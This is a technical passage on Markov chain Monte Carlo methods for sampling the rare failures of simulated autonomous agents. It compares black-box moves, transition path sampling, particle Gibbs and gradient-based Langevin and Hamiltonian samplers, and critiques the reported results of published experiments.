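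The component-wise move gives each entry its own small Metropolis step. The algorithm draws a new value near the old one, typically from an interval of width 2 around it, and accepts or rejects it using the entry's nominal density, without running a simulation. It then combines the entries into one candidate, runs a single rollout and accepts the candidate if the agent fails. Some entries keep their old values, but in a long sequence it is very unlikely that all of them do. The disturbances must be independent, at least after a transformation, but they need not be Gaussian.

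Papaioannou and colleagues later proposed the Crank–Nicolson formula for subset simulation under the name "conditional sampling", and found it simpler than the component-wise version and just as accurate. Au (2016), in *On MCMC algorithm for Subset Simulation*, showed that the formula is the limit of the component-wise move as the number of hidden variables representing each disturbance goes to infinity. The two behave similarly on long sequences. In the running example, component-wise steps from an interval of width 2 move z about as far as a Crank–Nicolson step with β = 0.47, and the chain accepts roughly 28% of them.

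Random-walk Metropolis also fits this two-stage scheme. A tester can check the nominal density first and simulate only the candidates that pass. Taking a fixed number of random-walk steps under p and running the simulator once at the end is also valid. Drawing repeatedly until a candidate passes the density check makes the sampler invalid, because the number of attempts then depends on the chain's current state. Papaioannou and colleagues examined a published algorithm that does this and found that its samples deviate from the target distribution.

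They recommend adjusting β until the chain accepts about 44% of candidates. They argue that acceptance depends only on the margin, so the chain resembles a one-dimensional one, for which 44% is close to the best rate. Numerical tests with 100 Gaussian variables supported this, and earlier work on the component-wise move found little difference between 30% and 50%. However, they measured efficiency for estimating the probability of passing the next threshold, and other values of β can be better for estimating other quantities. In the running example, one such quantity is the difference between the average gust in the first half of the run and in the second half. Setting β = 0.35 gives 44% acceptance and an effectively independent value of this difference about every 70 rollouts, while β = 0.5 gives one about every 60. Direct Monte Carlo needs 16,000 rollouts per failure, although it reaches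 both modes.

*Optimality conditions for MCMC in rare event risk analysis* (2026) replaces such rules of thumb with a theory. It expresses the correlation between successive samples in terms of a "failure mixing rate" and derives that rate's derivatives with respect to the step size. These derivatives involve the gradient of the simulator's response, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide.

### Redrawing part of a run

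A tester can also leave most of x unchanged and redraw one block from the nominal distribution. If the entries depend on each other, the tester must draw the block from its nominal distribution given the other entries. This move satisfies the balance condition for any nominal distribution, Gaussian or not.

When the block extends to the end of the run, the move also saves computing time. The rollout is unchanged up to the start of the block, so the tester can restart the simulator from a saved snapshot, provided the snapshot includes the agent's memory. Redrawing the last 10 of 100 steps then takes a tenth of the computation of a full rollout. In the running example, the chain accepts about 33% of these candidates, because the first 90 gusts supply most of the push. The rate drops to 1.5% if the chain redraws the last 50 steps, because it then discards half the push.

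| Move from a failure at z = 4.23 | Accepted, T = 100 | Accepted, T = 1,000 | Chance of reaching the other mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, σ = 0.2 | 26% | 0.1% | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| Crank–Nicolson, β = 0.2 | 76% | 76% | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| Crank–Nicolson, β = 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 3 × 10⁻⁵³ |
| Redraw the last tenth | 33% | 33% | 10⁻⁷¹ |
| Redraw the last half | 1.5% | 1.5% | 10⁻¹² |
| Redraw everything | 0.006% | 0.006% | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

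A sampler that only redraws the end of the run rarely changes the early disturbances. If the tester picks the cut at random, the chain accepts about 10% of candidates, but nearly all of those have late cuts. A step that changes any of the first ten gusts would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. The sampler also needs separate moves for the early disturbances, such as Crank–Nicolson steps on an early block, followed by a simulation of everything after it.

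Chemical physicists have used moves of this kind for decades to study molecular systems that take a very long time to cross from one stable state, A, to another, B. Transition path sampling, which Bolhuis, Chandler, Dellago and Geissler reviewed in 2002, runs a Markov chain over whole trajectories. Bolhuis describes its target as all the trajectories that cross the barrier and connect the stable states. The target becomes the failure distribution if we replace "reaches B" with "fails".

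In the basic step, called the shooting move, the algorithm slightly changes the current trajectory at one point, simulates a new trajectory from there, and accepts it if it still connects A with B (*Precision shooting*, 2008). *Practical guide to replica exchange transition interface sampling and forward flux sampling* (2022) distinguishes two-way shooting, which simulates both forward and backward in time, from one-way shooting, which replaces only part of the trajectory and suits very long trajectories. Redrawing the last part of x is one-way forward shooting. Chemists can redraw the early part by shooting backward, but a simulator that contains a policy with memory can seldom run in reverse.

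Long trajectories are also difficult because a tiny early change can have nearly the same effect as redrawing everything that follows. In molecular systems, small disturbances grow exponentially, and *Precision shooting* reports that trajectories typically separate within a few picoseconds. Making the early change smaller helps only up to a point, since double-precision arithmetic can't resolve displacements below about 10⁻¹⁵. Dense traffic may be similarly unstable, because one driver's slight delay could alter every later interaction.

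When the dynamics are random, the algorithm can keep the new noise close to the old along the whole path. *Path sampling with Stochastic Dynamics* does this with "brownian tube" moves, which become ordinary shooting when the correlation between old and new noise is zero. These moves apply the idea of the Crank–Nicolson move to the rest of the run. *Using Bayes formula to estimate rates of rare events* (2015) perturbs the momenta at the shooting point with a closely related Gaussian step and reports a mean acceptance rate of 90.6%.

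The tester may want to choose the cut based on the rollout, for instance just before the closest approach. The acceptance rule then needs a correction, because the probability of choosing the same cut in the reverse move might be different. *Revisiting Shooting Point Monte Carlo Methods for Transition Path Sampling* (2024) handles this by treating the rollout and the cut as a joint state of the chain. If s(k | x) is the probability of cutting rollout x at step k, the chain accepts a failing candidate x′ with probability min{1, s(k | x′)/s(k | x)}.

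*An Always-Accepting Algorithm for Transition Path Sampling* (Häupl, Falkner and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that generates only trajectories connecting the two states, accepts all of them, and corrects the resulting bias by reweighting. The team applied it to the formation of carbon dioxide hydrate crystals under conditions that conventional schemes struggle to sample. The method works only for random dynamics in which friction dominates inertia, which excludes most vehicles and aircraft.

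### Particle Gibbs

Particle Gibbs simulates many candidate runs, called particles, at each step of the chain instead of just one, and forces one of them to follow the current disturbance sequence. At intermediate times it can weight the particles by how promising they look, duplicate the good ones and drop the bad ones, but it always keeps the current sequence. At the end it picks one complete run as the next state, with probability proportional to the run's final weight. The forced particle ensures that the step preserves the target distribution, however few particles there are.

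The method needs informative weights before the end of the run. If the weights depend only on whether the run ends in failure, every particle except the retained failure is an ordinary nominal rollout. With 1,000 particles in the running example, there is a 6% chance that any of the 999 new runs fails, and even then the algorithm keeps the old failure about half the time. The chain therefore moves about once in 32,000 rollouts, twice as many as direct Monte Carlo needs to find a failure. Intermediate weights help, such as weights based on the current distance to the nearest obstacle. But repeated duplication leaves many particles with the same ancestor, so the early disturbances hardly change from one step of the chain to the next.

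Delecki and colleagues (2023) used particle Gibbs with 1,000 particles as a black-box baseline. For an inverted pendulum under a neural-network controller, 0.02% of its samples failed, against 0.3% for direct Monte Carlo. The share was also about 0.02% for the lunar lander. At the crosswalk, 17% of its samples failed, against 0.05% for direct Monte Carlo, but all of these failures came from sensor noise, and none involved the pedestrian changing course. A plausible reason for the poor results is that the target depends on the smallest distance to failure over the complete run, so the algorithm has little information to guide it before the run ends.

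### Independence Metropolis

Independence Metropolis draws each candidate from a fixed distribution g(x′) that does not depend on the current state, whereas all the earlier moves except particle Gibbs modify the current failure. If the target is proportional to p(x)·w(x), the chain accepts a candidate with probability min{1, v(x′)/v(x)}, where v(x) = p(x)w(x)/g(x). The closer g is to the target, the more often the chain accepts, and every accepted candidate is a completely new sequence.

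This is very efficient when g is good. In the running example, suppose g adds a push of 0.42 to each gust and leaves the fluctuations unchanged. Then 59% of candidates fail, the chain accepts 18%, and it needs only about 12 rollouts to produce an effectively independent set of fluctuations. But this g covers only the positive mode. A candidate in the negative mode appears once in 10¹⁶ draws, and if one did appear, its ratio v would be so large that the chain would reject almost every candidate for about 10¹⁶ steps.

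Small errors in g also add up over a long sequence. If g makes every gust 10% too variable, this error alone limits the acceptance rate to about 34% at T = 100 and 0.3% at T = 1,000.

Delecki and colleagues (2024) make the fitting problem smaller by working one time step at a time. A neural network takes the simulator's current state and returns the mean and covariance of a Gaussian for the next disturbance. The network starts as a copy of the nominal distribution, and each iteration then has three stages:

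1. Simulate N new runs with disturbances from the network.
2. Pair each new run with one of N stored runs, and replace the stored run if the independence Metropolis rule accepts the new one under the logistic smoothed target.
3. Adjust the network so that the stored runs become more likely under it.

They tested the method on four systems with failure probabilities between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵. The largest was a ground-collision avoidance system for the F-16 fighter, with six disturbances at each of 200 steps. In that system, the network learned to increase the error in the observed roll angle just before the controller pulls up, which delays the manoeuvre. On the pendulum, the network covered falls in both directions, whereas the cross-entropy method, which fitted one disturbance distribution for all states, found falls in only one direction. The network also serves as the proposal distribution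 for estimating μ.

Because the network learns from the chain's own samples, both can keep missing a failure mode that the chain has never visited. A chain that uses its history to choose candidates also loses the simple guarantee of detailed balance. It is safest to stop the fitting, fix g, and then collect the final samples.

### Discrete disturbances

Some disturbances are events rather than quantities, such as a sensor dropping out or another driver deciding to change lanes. The proof of the acceptance rule does not require x to be continuous, so it still holds with probabilities in place of densities. The tester can redraw one event, or a block of them, from the nominal distribution and accept the change if the run still fails. For problems that mix discrete and continuous inputs, Dawson and Fan suggest resampling in blocks. The chain can alternate between redrawing events and taking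 Crank–Nicolson steps on the continuous part.

The simulator can also generate each event from a continuous number. Wang describes the inversion method, which turns a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 into a draw from any one-dimensional distribution. For example, a dropout with a 1% chance occurs when the number is below 0.01. The chain can then sample these numbers, or Gaussian variables that are converted to them. The margin still jumps when a number crosses its threshold, but black-box moves don't use the margin's slope.

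A chain can get stuck when failures depend on rare events. Suppose a collision requires a dropout, which has a 1% chance of occurring at each time step and could cause the collision at any of several. Redrawing the time step that contains the dropout removes it 99% of the time, and the run becomes safe. To move the dropout by redrawing, the chain would first have to add a second one and then remove the first. Swapping the disturbances at two time steps can do this in a single move. If the disturbances are independent and follow the same distribution at every time step, the swap leaves the run's nominal probability unchanged.

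The same reasoning applies to agents that read text. The disturbances can be a simulated user's messages, with a language model supplying their nominal distribution. A suffix redraw keeps the conversation up to some point, samples new user messages from the language model as the agent replies, and accepts the new conversation if the agent still fails. If the agent's replies are also sampled, x must include those random choices.

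Changing one word in the middle is harder, because the later messages may be much less likely after the new word. The tester would have to include the language model's probabilities for all the later user text in the acceptance ratio. Inversion avoids this by making x the list of random numbers the model uses to pick its words. The tester can change any of these numbers without that correction, but every later word may also change, so a small move in x can produce an entirely different conversation.

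## Samplers that use gradients of the simulator

A black-box chain gets one useful number from each rollout, the margin. If the simulator, the policy and the margin all run in software that supports automatic differentiation, the same rollout can also give the slope of the margin with respect to every disturbance. With 100 gusts, the rollout gives 100 slopes, which a gradient-based sampler uses to decide which gusts to change, and in which direction, to move its candidates toward failures. The slopes require extra computation, and they can be misleading when the simulation contains collisions or other sudden events.

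### Differentiating a rollout

Write s_t for everything the simulator carries from one time step to the next, including the agent's memory. At each step, the sensors turn s_t and the disturbance x_t into an observation o_t (which includes whatever the agent remembers), the policy turns o_t into an action u_t, and the dynamics produce the next state:

o_t = h(s_t, x_t),  u_t = π_θ(o_t),  s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t, x_t)

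A disturbance can act on the next state directly, as a gust does, or through the sensors and the policy, as when a misread position leads the agent to brake late. Let B_t be the sum of both effects for a small change in x_t, and let A_t be the corresponding sum for a small change in s_t:

A_t = ∂f/∂s + ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂o · ∂h/∂s

B_t = ∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂o · ∂h/∂x

Backpropagation runs the rollout forward, stores the intermediate values, and then works backward from the last state. At each step it updates λ_t, the slope of the margin with respect to s_t, and reads off the slope for the disturbance:

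λ_t = ∂m/∂s_t + λ_{t+1} A_t,  ∂m/∂x_t = λ_{t+1} B_t

Dawson and colleagues apply the same chain rule in RADIUM, where the sensor can be a camera and h is the program that renders its image.

The sampler needs the slope of the log target, which also includes the nominal density. For the weight exp(−k[m]₊), it is

∂log p̃/∂x_t = ∂log p/∂x_t − k · ∂m/∂x_t

when the rollout is safe, and ∂log p/∂x_t alone when it fails. With the Gaussian penalty, m/ε takes the place of k. In the running example, every gust moves the margin equally, by −1/10 per unit when the sum is positive. With k = 10, the slope for each gust is therefore 1 − x_t in a safe run and −x_t in a failing one.

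A tester could get the same slopes from an ordinary simulator by finite differences, which means nudging one input at a time and running the simulation again. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) mentions this option for simulators such as MuJoCo and Bullet. It takes 100 extra rollouts for 100 gusts, and 1,280 for the drone swarm that Dawson and Fan tested. Backpropagation gets all the slopes in a single backward pass. Dawson and colleagues timed rollouts with and without it:

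| Task | Rollout alone | With gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation of 10 drones | 0.628 s | 0.714 s | 1.1 |
| Power grid with 57 nodes | 0.0107 s | 0.0136 s | 1.3 |
| Search with 12 seekers and 20 hiders | 0.0046 s | 0.0107 s | 2.3 |
| Highway driving with a camera | 0.70 s | 1.72 s | 2.5 |
| Intersection driving with a camera | 2.22 s | 6.65 s | 3.0 |
| Drone with a camera, dynamic scene | 0.39 s | 1.83 s | 4.7 |

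The backward pass also uses a lot of memory, because it needs the stored values from every step. Some simulators find the next state with an iterative solver, as is common in robotic manipulation. Dawson and colleagues warn that differentiating through the solver's iterations usually gives poor gradients. They recommend using the implicit function theorem to compute the gradient from the equation that the solution satisfies.

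### The Langevin step

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm adds a push along the gradient to the random walk. Dawson and Fan use it as their gradient-based sampler. With step size τ, each step works as follows:

1. Take the gradient of log p̃ at the current sequence x, which is already available from the previous step.
2. Form the candidate x′ = x + τ · ∇log p̃(x) + √(2τ) · ξ, where ξ is a vector of independent unit Gaussians.
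3. Run the simulator on x′ and compute the margin and the gradient there.
4. Accept x′ with probability min{1, p̃(x′) g(x | x′) / [p̃(x) g(x′ | x)]}, where g(x′ | x) is the Gaussian density of the candidate in step 2.

The g terms no longer cancel, because the push makes uphill moves more likely than downhill ones. Leaving out step 4 gives the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, whose samples deviate from the target by an amount that depends on τ. Leaving out the noise as well gives plain gradient ascent.

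Suppose k = 10 and τ = 0.02, and the chain in the running example is at a safe sequence with z = 3.5. The push moves each gust by 0.02 · (1 − x_t), so a gust of −1 rises to −0.96 and a gust of 2 falls to 1.98. Over the whole sequence, the push raises z by 0.02 · (10 − 3.5) = 0.13. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. If it adds 0.10 to z, the candidate has z = 3.73. Its log target is 1.47 higher, but the reverse move is less likely than the forward one by 1.45 on the log scale. The difference is slightly positive, so the chain is almost certain to accept.

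A step that is too long overshoots the threshold. With τ = 0.125, the push from z = 3.9 produces a candidate at 4.66, which the chain accepts only about 10% of the time.

Much of the algorithm's advantage over a random walk comes from the gradient of log p(x), which the tester knows without differentiating the simulator. In the 99 directions that don't affect failure, this gradient makes the Langevin step shrink x slightly before adding noise. Considering those directions alone, the chain would accept 99% of candidates for T = 100 and 97% for T = 1,000, where the random walk accepted only 0.1%. The Crank–Nicolson move shrinks x in almost the same way, so the two samplers generate nearly identical candidates inside the failure region, where the penalty is flat.

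The simulator's gradient helps most while the chain is moving toward a failure. Starting from an ordinary run at z = 1, the Langevin chain reaches the threshold in about 20 steps, while a Crank–Nicolson chain with the same amount of noise and the same smoothed target takes roughly 70. If the gradient makes each rollout take two or three times as much computation, most of that advantage disappears. However, the running example is an easy case for black-box moves because only one combination of gusts matters. When a failure requires many conditions to hold at once, random candidates break at least one of them more often, so gradients help more.

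### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the No-U-Turn rule

A Langevin chain draws new noise at every step, so it still wanders. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reduces the wandering by giving the chain momentum. It treats x as the position of a particle that rolls over a landscape whose height is −log p̃(x). The particle's total energy is

H(x, r) = −log p̃(x) + |r|²/2

where r is a momentum vector with one entry per disturbance. To make a candidate, the algorithm draws r from a unit Gaussian and follows the particle for several "leapfrog" steps of length δ:

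r ← r + (δ/2) · ∇log p̃(x)

x ← x + δ · r

r ← r + (δ/2) · ∇log p̃(x)

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then accepts the end point with probability min{1, exp(H_start − H_end)}, where H is the total energy. An exact simulation of the motion would conserve energy, so only the error in the leapfrog steps causes rejections. A path can therefore end far from where it began and still have a good chance of acceptance. Each leapfrog step requires one rollout and its gradient. A single leapfrog step of size δ followed by an accept-or-reject decision is the same as a Langevin step of size τ = δ²/2 with that decision.

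Hoffman and Gelman (2011), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, estimate that the computation needed for one independent sample in D dimensions grows roughly as D^(5/4) for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and as D² for a random walk. In the running example, the particle's motion in the 99 irrelevant directions is a rotation that swaps position and momentum after a quarter turn. With δ = 0.2, a quarter turn takes about eight leapfrog steps and gives a completely new set of fluctuations. The corresponding Langevin chain needs about 100 steps. If the Hamiltonian chain rejects half its candidates, it needs about 24 gradient evaluations per independent draw, still fewer than the 60 or so rollouts that the Crank–Nicolson chain needs.

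The threshold limits how large δ can be. Suppose the particle is just inside the failure region at z = 4.1, moving towards the safe region with a momentum of −1. One leapfrog step with δ = 0.2 takes it to z = 3.82, where the penalty pushes it back. With k = 10, the energy error is 0.5 and the acceptance probability is 60%. With k = 40, the error is 8.1 and the acceptance probability falls to 0.03%.

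The length of the path is also hard to choose. A short path gives a random walk, and a long one curves back towards its start and wastes rollouts. Stopping as soon as the particle turns back would be a natural rule, but Hoffman and Gelman point out that it breaks the reversibility on which the acceptance rule depends. Their No-U-Turn Sampler avoids this by extending the path in both directions:

1. Draw a momentum r, then draw a level u uniformly between zero and exp(−H) at the current point.
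2. Choose forward or backward in time at random and take one leapfrog step. Choose again and take two steps from the corresponding end of the path, then four, then eight, doubling the path each time.
3. Stop when the two ends of the path begin to approach each other. The test is whether the line between the ends makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the momentum at either end. The algorithm applies the same test to each half of the path, each quarter, and so on.
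4. Pick the next state at random from the visited points whose value of exp(−H) is at least u, leaving out any points from which the algorithm could not have built the same path.

The sampler also tunes δ automatically, so a tester can use it without setting either the step size or the path length.

### Three systems tested with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Delecki and colleagues used the No-U-Turn Sampler in their 2023 paper. They wrote each simulator and agent in Julia, differentiated them with the Zygote package, and sampled with an existing statistical library.

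The smallest system was an inverted pendulum kept upright by a neural network with two layers of 32 units. Random torques disturbed the pendulum at 50 time steps, and it failed when it leaned more than 0.5 radians, the angle at which gravity's torque exceeds the motor's maximum. The experiment used 10 chains of 1,000 samples each.

For the car approaching a pedestrian, with the Intelligent Driver Model in control, they ran 20 chains of 1,000 samples.

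The lunar lander fails if it lands faster than 6 metres per second. Sampling its failures took 30 chains of 1,000 samples each. The lander's original policy was a lookup table, which has no useful gradient, so the team trained a neural network to imitate the table and tested the network instead. The gradient had to pass through this network and the Kalman filter that estimates the lander's state.

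The Hamiltonian chains produced failures in 98% of samples for the pendulum, 78% for the car and 16% for the lander, compared with 0.3%, 0.05% and 0.003% for direct Monte Carlo. The Hamiltonian failures also covered a wider range of disturbances than either baseline's.

These shares exaggerate the practical advantage, because each Hamiltonian sample takes several rollouts and their gradients. According to the paper's running times, one sample took 11 times as long as a direct Monte Carlo rollout for the pendulum, 13 times for the car and 29 times for the lander. Failures per second is a fairer measure, but the paper's rates don't match its other numbers. The table gives rates recomputed as the number of samples times the failure share, divided by the running time.

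| System and method | Failing samples | Minutes | Failures per second, recomputed | Failures per second, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, Hamiltonian | 9,800 | 22 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Pendulum, particle Gibbs | 2 | 27 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| Pendulum, direct | 30 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Car, Hamiltonian | 15,600 | 40 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Car, particle Gibbs | 3,400 | 40 | 1.4 | 0.0065 |
| Car, direct | 10 | 3 | 0.056 | 0.85 |
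| Lander, Hamiltonian | 4,800 | 375 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Lander, particle Gibbs | 7 | 810 | 0.00015 | 0.000033 |
| Lander, direct | about 1 | 13 | 0.0012 | 0.17 |

Delecki and colleagues state that their method finds failures 5 to 10 times faster than the baselines. By the recomputed rates, it is about 30 times as fast as direct Monte Carlo for the pendulum, 120 times for the car and 190 times for the lander. The lander figure is very uncertain because direct sampling found only about one failure. The recomputed rate of particle Gibbs for the car is much higher than the printed rate, and is about a fifth of the Hamiltonian rate.

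These ratios count all failing samples equally, because the paper doesn't report effective sample sizes. For the pendulum, direct sampling would be just as efficient if only one in 30 of the failures found by the Hamiltonian sampler were effectively independent. Direct sampling could collect 100 exact draws from the failure distribution in about seven minutes for the pendulum, half an hour for the car, and about a day for the lander, so it is impractical only for the lander.

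### What the convergence theorem covers

Dawson and Fan prove that the number of Langevin steps required is at most of order d² for d disturbances, ignoring logarithms, if c > L (m > L in the paper's notation). Here L is the maximum rate at which the slope of the cost J can change, and c is how strongly the nominal log-density curves downward outside a central region of radius R.

The appendix of *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the full bound, which also contains the factor e^(40LR²). With L = 0.5, this factor is about 5 × 10⁸ for R = 1 and about 6 × 10³⁴ for R = 2. The radius R may also grow with the length of the run. A typical sequence of T unit-sized disturbances lies about √T from the centre, so a sequence of 100 lies about 10 away. If the central region has to include such sequences, LR² grows in proportion to T and the bound grows exponentially.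 Ma, Chen and colleagues state that the bound is polynomial in d only if LR² grows no faster than log d.

For Gaussian disturbances the factor disappears, because the log-density has the same curvature everywhere and R can be zero. But the condition c > L then means the log target curves downward everywhere in every direction, so it has a single peak. With Gaussian disturbances, the theorem therefore never applies to a target with two separate failure modes, as in the running example at k = 10.

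Adding momentum doesn't remove the problem. *Sharp convergence rates for Langevin dynamics in the nonconvex setting* (2018) bounds the number of steps by a multiple of d for an ordinary Langevin sampler and of √d for one with momentum, but both bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with LR².

The theorem also doesn't prove that gradients work better than a random walk, although Dawson and Fan use it to support that conclusion. It gives an upper bound for the Langevin chain but no lower bound for any gradient-free chain. The most important constant in the proof is a property of the target rather than the sampler, and Ma and colleagues expect similar rates for other sampling algorithms.

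### Gradient-based and random-walk chains compared

The case for gradients over a random walk therefore depends on experiments. Dawson and Fan ran their method for finding and repairing failures with each sampler, using four random seeds and the same number of samples. After every round, they measured how well the best repaired design performed on 100 randomly drawn test cases. The Langevin version converged much faster on the search and power-grid problems, by a wider margin in higher dimensions. Dawson and Fan contradict themselves about the drone formation, writing in the same sentence that the samplers performed similarly on it and that Langevin was much faster.

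Dawson and Fan report that gradients cut the number of iterations by up to half but typically multiply the running time by two to three, so the two effects roughly cancel for a problem of moderate size. They argue that the larger savings in high dimensions make up for the added time. The comparison also measures the quality of repaired designs, so it is only indirect evidence about how well either chain samples failures.

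In the later RADIUM experiments, the gradient-based version reached lower failure rates than the random-walk version on problems without cameras. Both had the same sample budget, but not the same computing time. Only the gradient-based version ended with "quenching", a final stretch of gradient descent without the sampling noise, used to improve the result. Some of its advantage may therefore come from gradient descent rather than sampling.

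Neither Dawson's group nor Delecki and colleagues (2023) compared gradient-based sampling with the Crank–Nicolson move, so the published results don't show how much a tester would gain by using gradients instead of the best black-box chain.

Accurate gradients are harder to get in the tasks with cameras. When one object passes in front of another, a pixel's colour jumps, and the derivative of the rendered image misses the jump or becomes very large. Ordinary adversarial gradient descent did no better than black-box search on these tasks, and Dawson and colleagues suspect that the renderer's gradients were poor. Their Langevin version did better on some tasks. They attribute this to its accept-or-reject step, which can reject the large moves that badly behaved gradients cause.

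The gradient affects the acceptance ratio only through the candidate density g. If the tester uses the same rule to compute g in both directions and runs the real simulator to get p̃, detailed balance holds even if the gradient is wrong. Suppose a bug in the running example reverses the sign of the margin's gradient. From z = 3.5, the push now leads to z = 3.23, and the chain accepts that candidate about 0.5% of the time. The chain becomes very slow, but its target is still correct. Unadjusted Langevin has no acceptance step, so it would drift away from the failures.

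### Contact, jumps and chaos

Correct gradients can also be unhelpful. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for policy training in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* Policy training requires estimating the slope of a cost averaged over random noise. A first-order estimate averages the simulator's own gradients, while a zeroth-order estimate uses only the costs of noisy runs.

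The first-order estimate fails when the cost jumps. A step function is flat on either side of its jump, so every sampled gradient is zero, even though the average cost changes as the jump gets closer. Replacing the jump with a short, steep ramp makes the estimate correct in theory, but not with a realistic number of samples. Suppose one run in a thousand lands on the ramp, where the gradient is 1,000, and the gradient is zero elsewhere. The true average gradient is 1, but about 90% of the time, all 100 runs in a batch will have a gradient of zero, and the error will be undetectable from those runs alone. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias".

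The effect appeared in simulations with friction and collisions. When one block pushed another through a simulated spring, first-order gradients worked better for a soft spring with a stiffness of 10, and zeroth-order estimates worked better at a stiffness of 1,000. In a tennis-like game, a controller trained on first-order gradients still missed many balls.

A Markov chain doesn't average gradients, so these results carry over only in part. Where the gradient is zero because of a jump, a Langevin chain loses its guidance but does no worse than a black-box chain. A steep ramp causes more trouble. If the slope for one gust is 1,000 and τ = 0.02, the push moves that gust by 20 standard deviations. The chain almost always rejects the candidate and stays where it is, so the next candidate gets the same push. Detailed balance still holds, so the chain rarely enters such places but stays for a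 long time when it does. A tester can limit the damage by capping the gradient, which the acceptance rule allows, or by mixing in some Crank–Nicolson steps.

Later results are mixed on how much jumps matter in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, confirmed that bias near jumps causes failures in the original test problems. They then trained controllers for three standard simulated systems: a cart with a pole, a hopping robot and a four-legged robot. They made contact with the ground 10 to 50 times stiffer for both robots. The main difficulty in these systems was variance, meaning that gradients from similar runs differed too much. Weighting zeroth-order and first-order estimates by their variance at each time step worked well without any test for jumps. The hopping robot still learned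 better from zeroth-order estimates alone than from first-order estimates alone.

This kind of variance also slows a sampler. The acceptance ratio depends on the gradients at both ends of a move. If they point in unrelated directions, the reverse move becomes very unlikely and the chain rejects the candidate. The natural counterpart to Onoda and colleagues' weighting by time step is to give the disturbances at each time step their own step size.

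Long runs can make gradients vary this much even without contact. The slope for an early disturbance contains the product of all the later matrices A_t. Metz, Freeman and colleagues explain in *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) that this product tends to grow exponentially when the matrices have eigenvalues above one. If each step amplifies a deviation by 10%, a disturbance at the start of a 100-step run has about 14,000 times as much influence on the final state as one at the end. In chaotic systems, the sign and direction of that influence also change unpredictably between neighbouring sequences.

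Metz and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated four-legged robot. Over a few time steps, its loss varied smoothly with the policy parameters. Over more steps the loss became jagged, although its average over many random seeds stayed smooth. The variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the length of the run, and Suh and colleagues saw the same growth in a double pendulum. *PIPPS* (2019) adds that capping large gradients prevents huge steps but doesn't help once the gradient's direction is effectively random.

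A working controller counteracts this growth by correcting deviations. If it removes 10% of a deviation at every step, the first of 100 disturbances has almost no effect on the final state, and its tiny gradient is accurate. Growth is more likely near failures, where the controller can become unable to correct deviations. The pendulum's motor, for example, can't stop the fall once the lean exceeds 0.5 radians. Gradient-based chains therefore work best with short runs, smooth physics and an agent that corrects its errors, while black-box moves are better suited to dense traffic or repeated collisions.

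### Surrogate gradients and current simulators

The accept-or-reject step also allows a tester to take gradients from a surrogate, a differentiable model that imitates the simulator but takes less compute to run, such as a neural network trained to predict the margin from x. The chain can use the surrogate's gradient to make candidates and the real simulator to accept or reject them. Errors in the surrogate then make the chain slower but don't change its target. Delecki and colleagues (2023) suggest surrogates for systems that don't support automatic differentiation, but leave them to future work.

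Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can also use the gradient of a surrogate. Each leapfrog update changes x by an amount that depends only on r, or r by an amount that depends only on x, so the path remains reversible with any fixed gradient function. The sampler can therefore follow a path on the surrogate and run the real simulator only once, at the end point. If the gradient function contains fresh random noise at every call, as stochastic gradient approximations do, the usual acceptance rule no longer guarantees samples from the right target distribution.

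A surrogate needs to be accurate near failures, which are rare in its training data, so Dawson and colleagues consider models of the whole system unsuitable for rare events. A more limited approach keeps the real simulator and simplifies only the backward pass. Dawson and colleagues cite earlier work that generated failures in driving scenarios without backpropagating through the renderer. A tester could also generate candidates using gradients from a version of the simulator with softer contacts, then run them in the real simulator. The real test should keep its original contacts because softening them would change which runs fail.

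Differentiable physics has become easier to obtain. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists Brax, MuJoCo's MJX version, DiffTaichi, and NVIDIA's Warp and Newton as current frameworks that provide derivatives on GPUs, and it uses Warp and Newton for a robot-arm task. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* notes that several such tools generate the code for the backward pass automatically, which is critical for speed. According to the same paper, how best to use differentiable simulation and combine it with learned dynamics models is an open question.

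These frameworks differentiate the physics, but a test also needs gradients through the sensors and the agent. Dawson and colleagues had to write their own simulator and renderer in 2024 because no existing environment combined differentiable versions of both, and they couldn't use the popular driving simulator CARLA. The agent may be harder to replace, because a commercial planner may contain searches, lookup tables and hand-written rules that have no useful derivative. Imitating the planner with a neural network, as Delecki and colleagues did for the lander, makes the gradient available but changes the system under test. The tester would then have to replay the sampled disturbances with the original agent to find out which still cause a failure.

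## Starting the chains and reaching every kind of failure

A Markov chain needs a starting point, and most of the samplers described so far stay in the failure mode where they start. Gradients and well-chosen step sizes help a chain explore that mode, but they don't provide the locations of other modes.

### Finding a first failure

A smoothed target is often enough to get a chain started. But in a real simulator, the chain can spend a long time on a flat stretch of the margin, or in a dip where the agent nearly fails but no small change brings it closer to failure. A tester can instead run an optimiser first and start the chain from its result. An optimiser doesn't have to preserve a probability distribution, so it can take steps that a chain would reject.

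For the lunar lander, Delecki and colleagues (2023) used particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is a complete disturbance sequence with a velocity. At every iteration, the algorithm steers each particle partly towards the best sequence it has found and partly towards the best that any particle has found, where the best sequence is the one with the highest density under the smoothed target. With five particles and 100 iterations, this used about 500 rollouts per chain, or 15,000 for all 30 chains. Direct sampling needs about 33,000 rollouts to find a single failure of the lander.

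However, an optimiser moves towards the most likely failure, which lacks the fluctuations of a typical one. In the running example, a Crank–Nicolson chain with β = 0.2 started there needs about 110 accepted moves, or 170 rollouts, to develop these fluctuations. The tester should discard the samples from this period.

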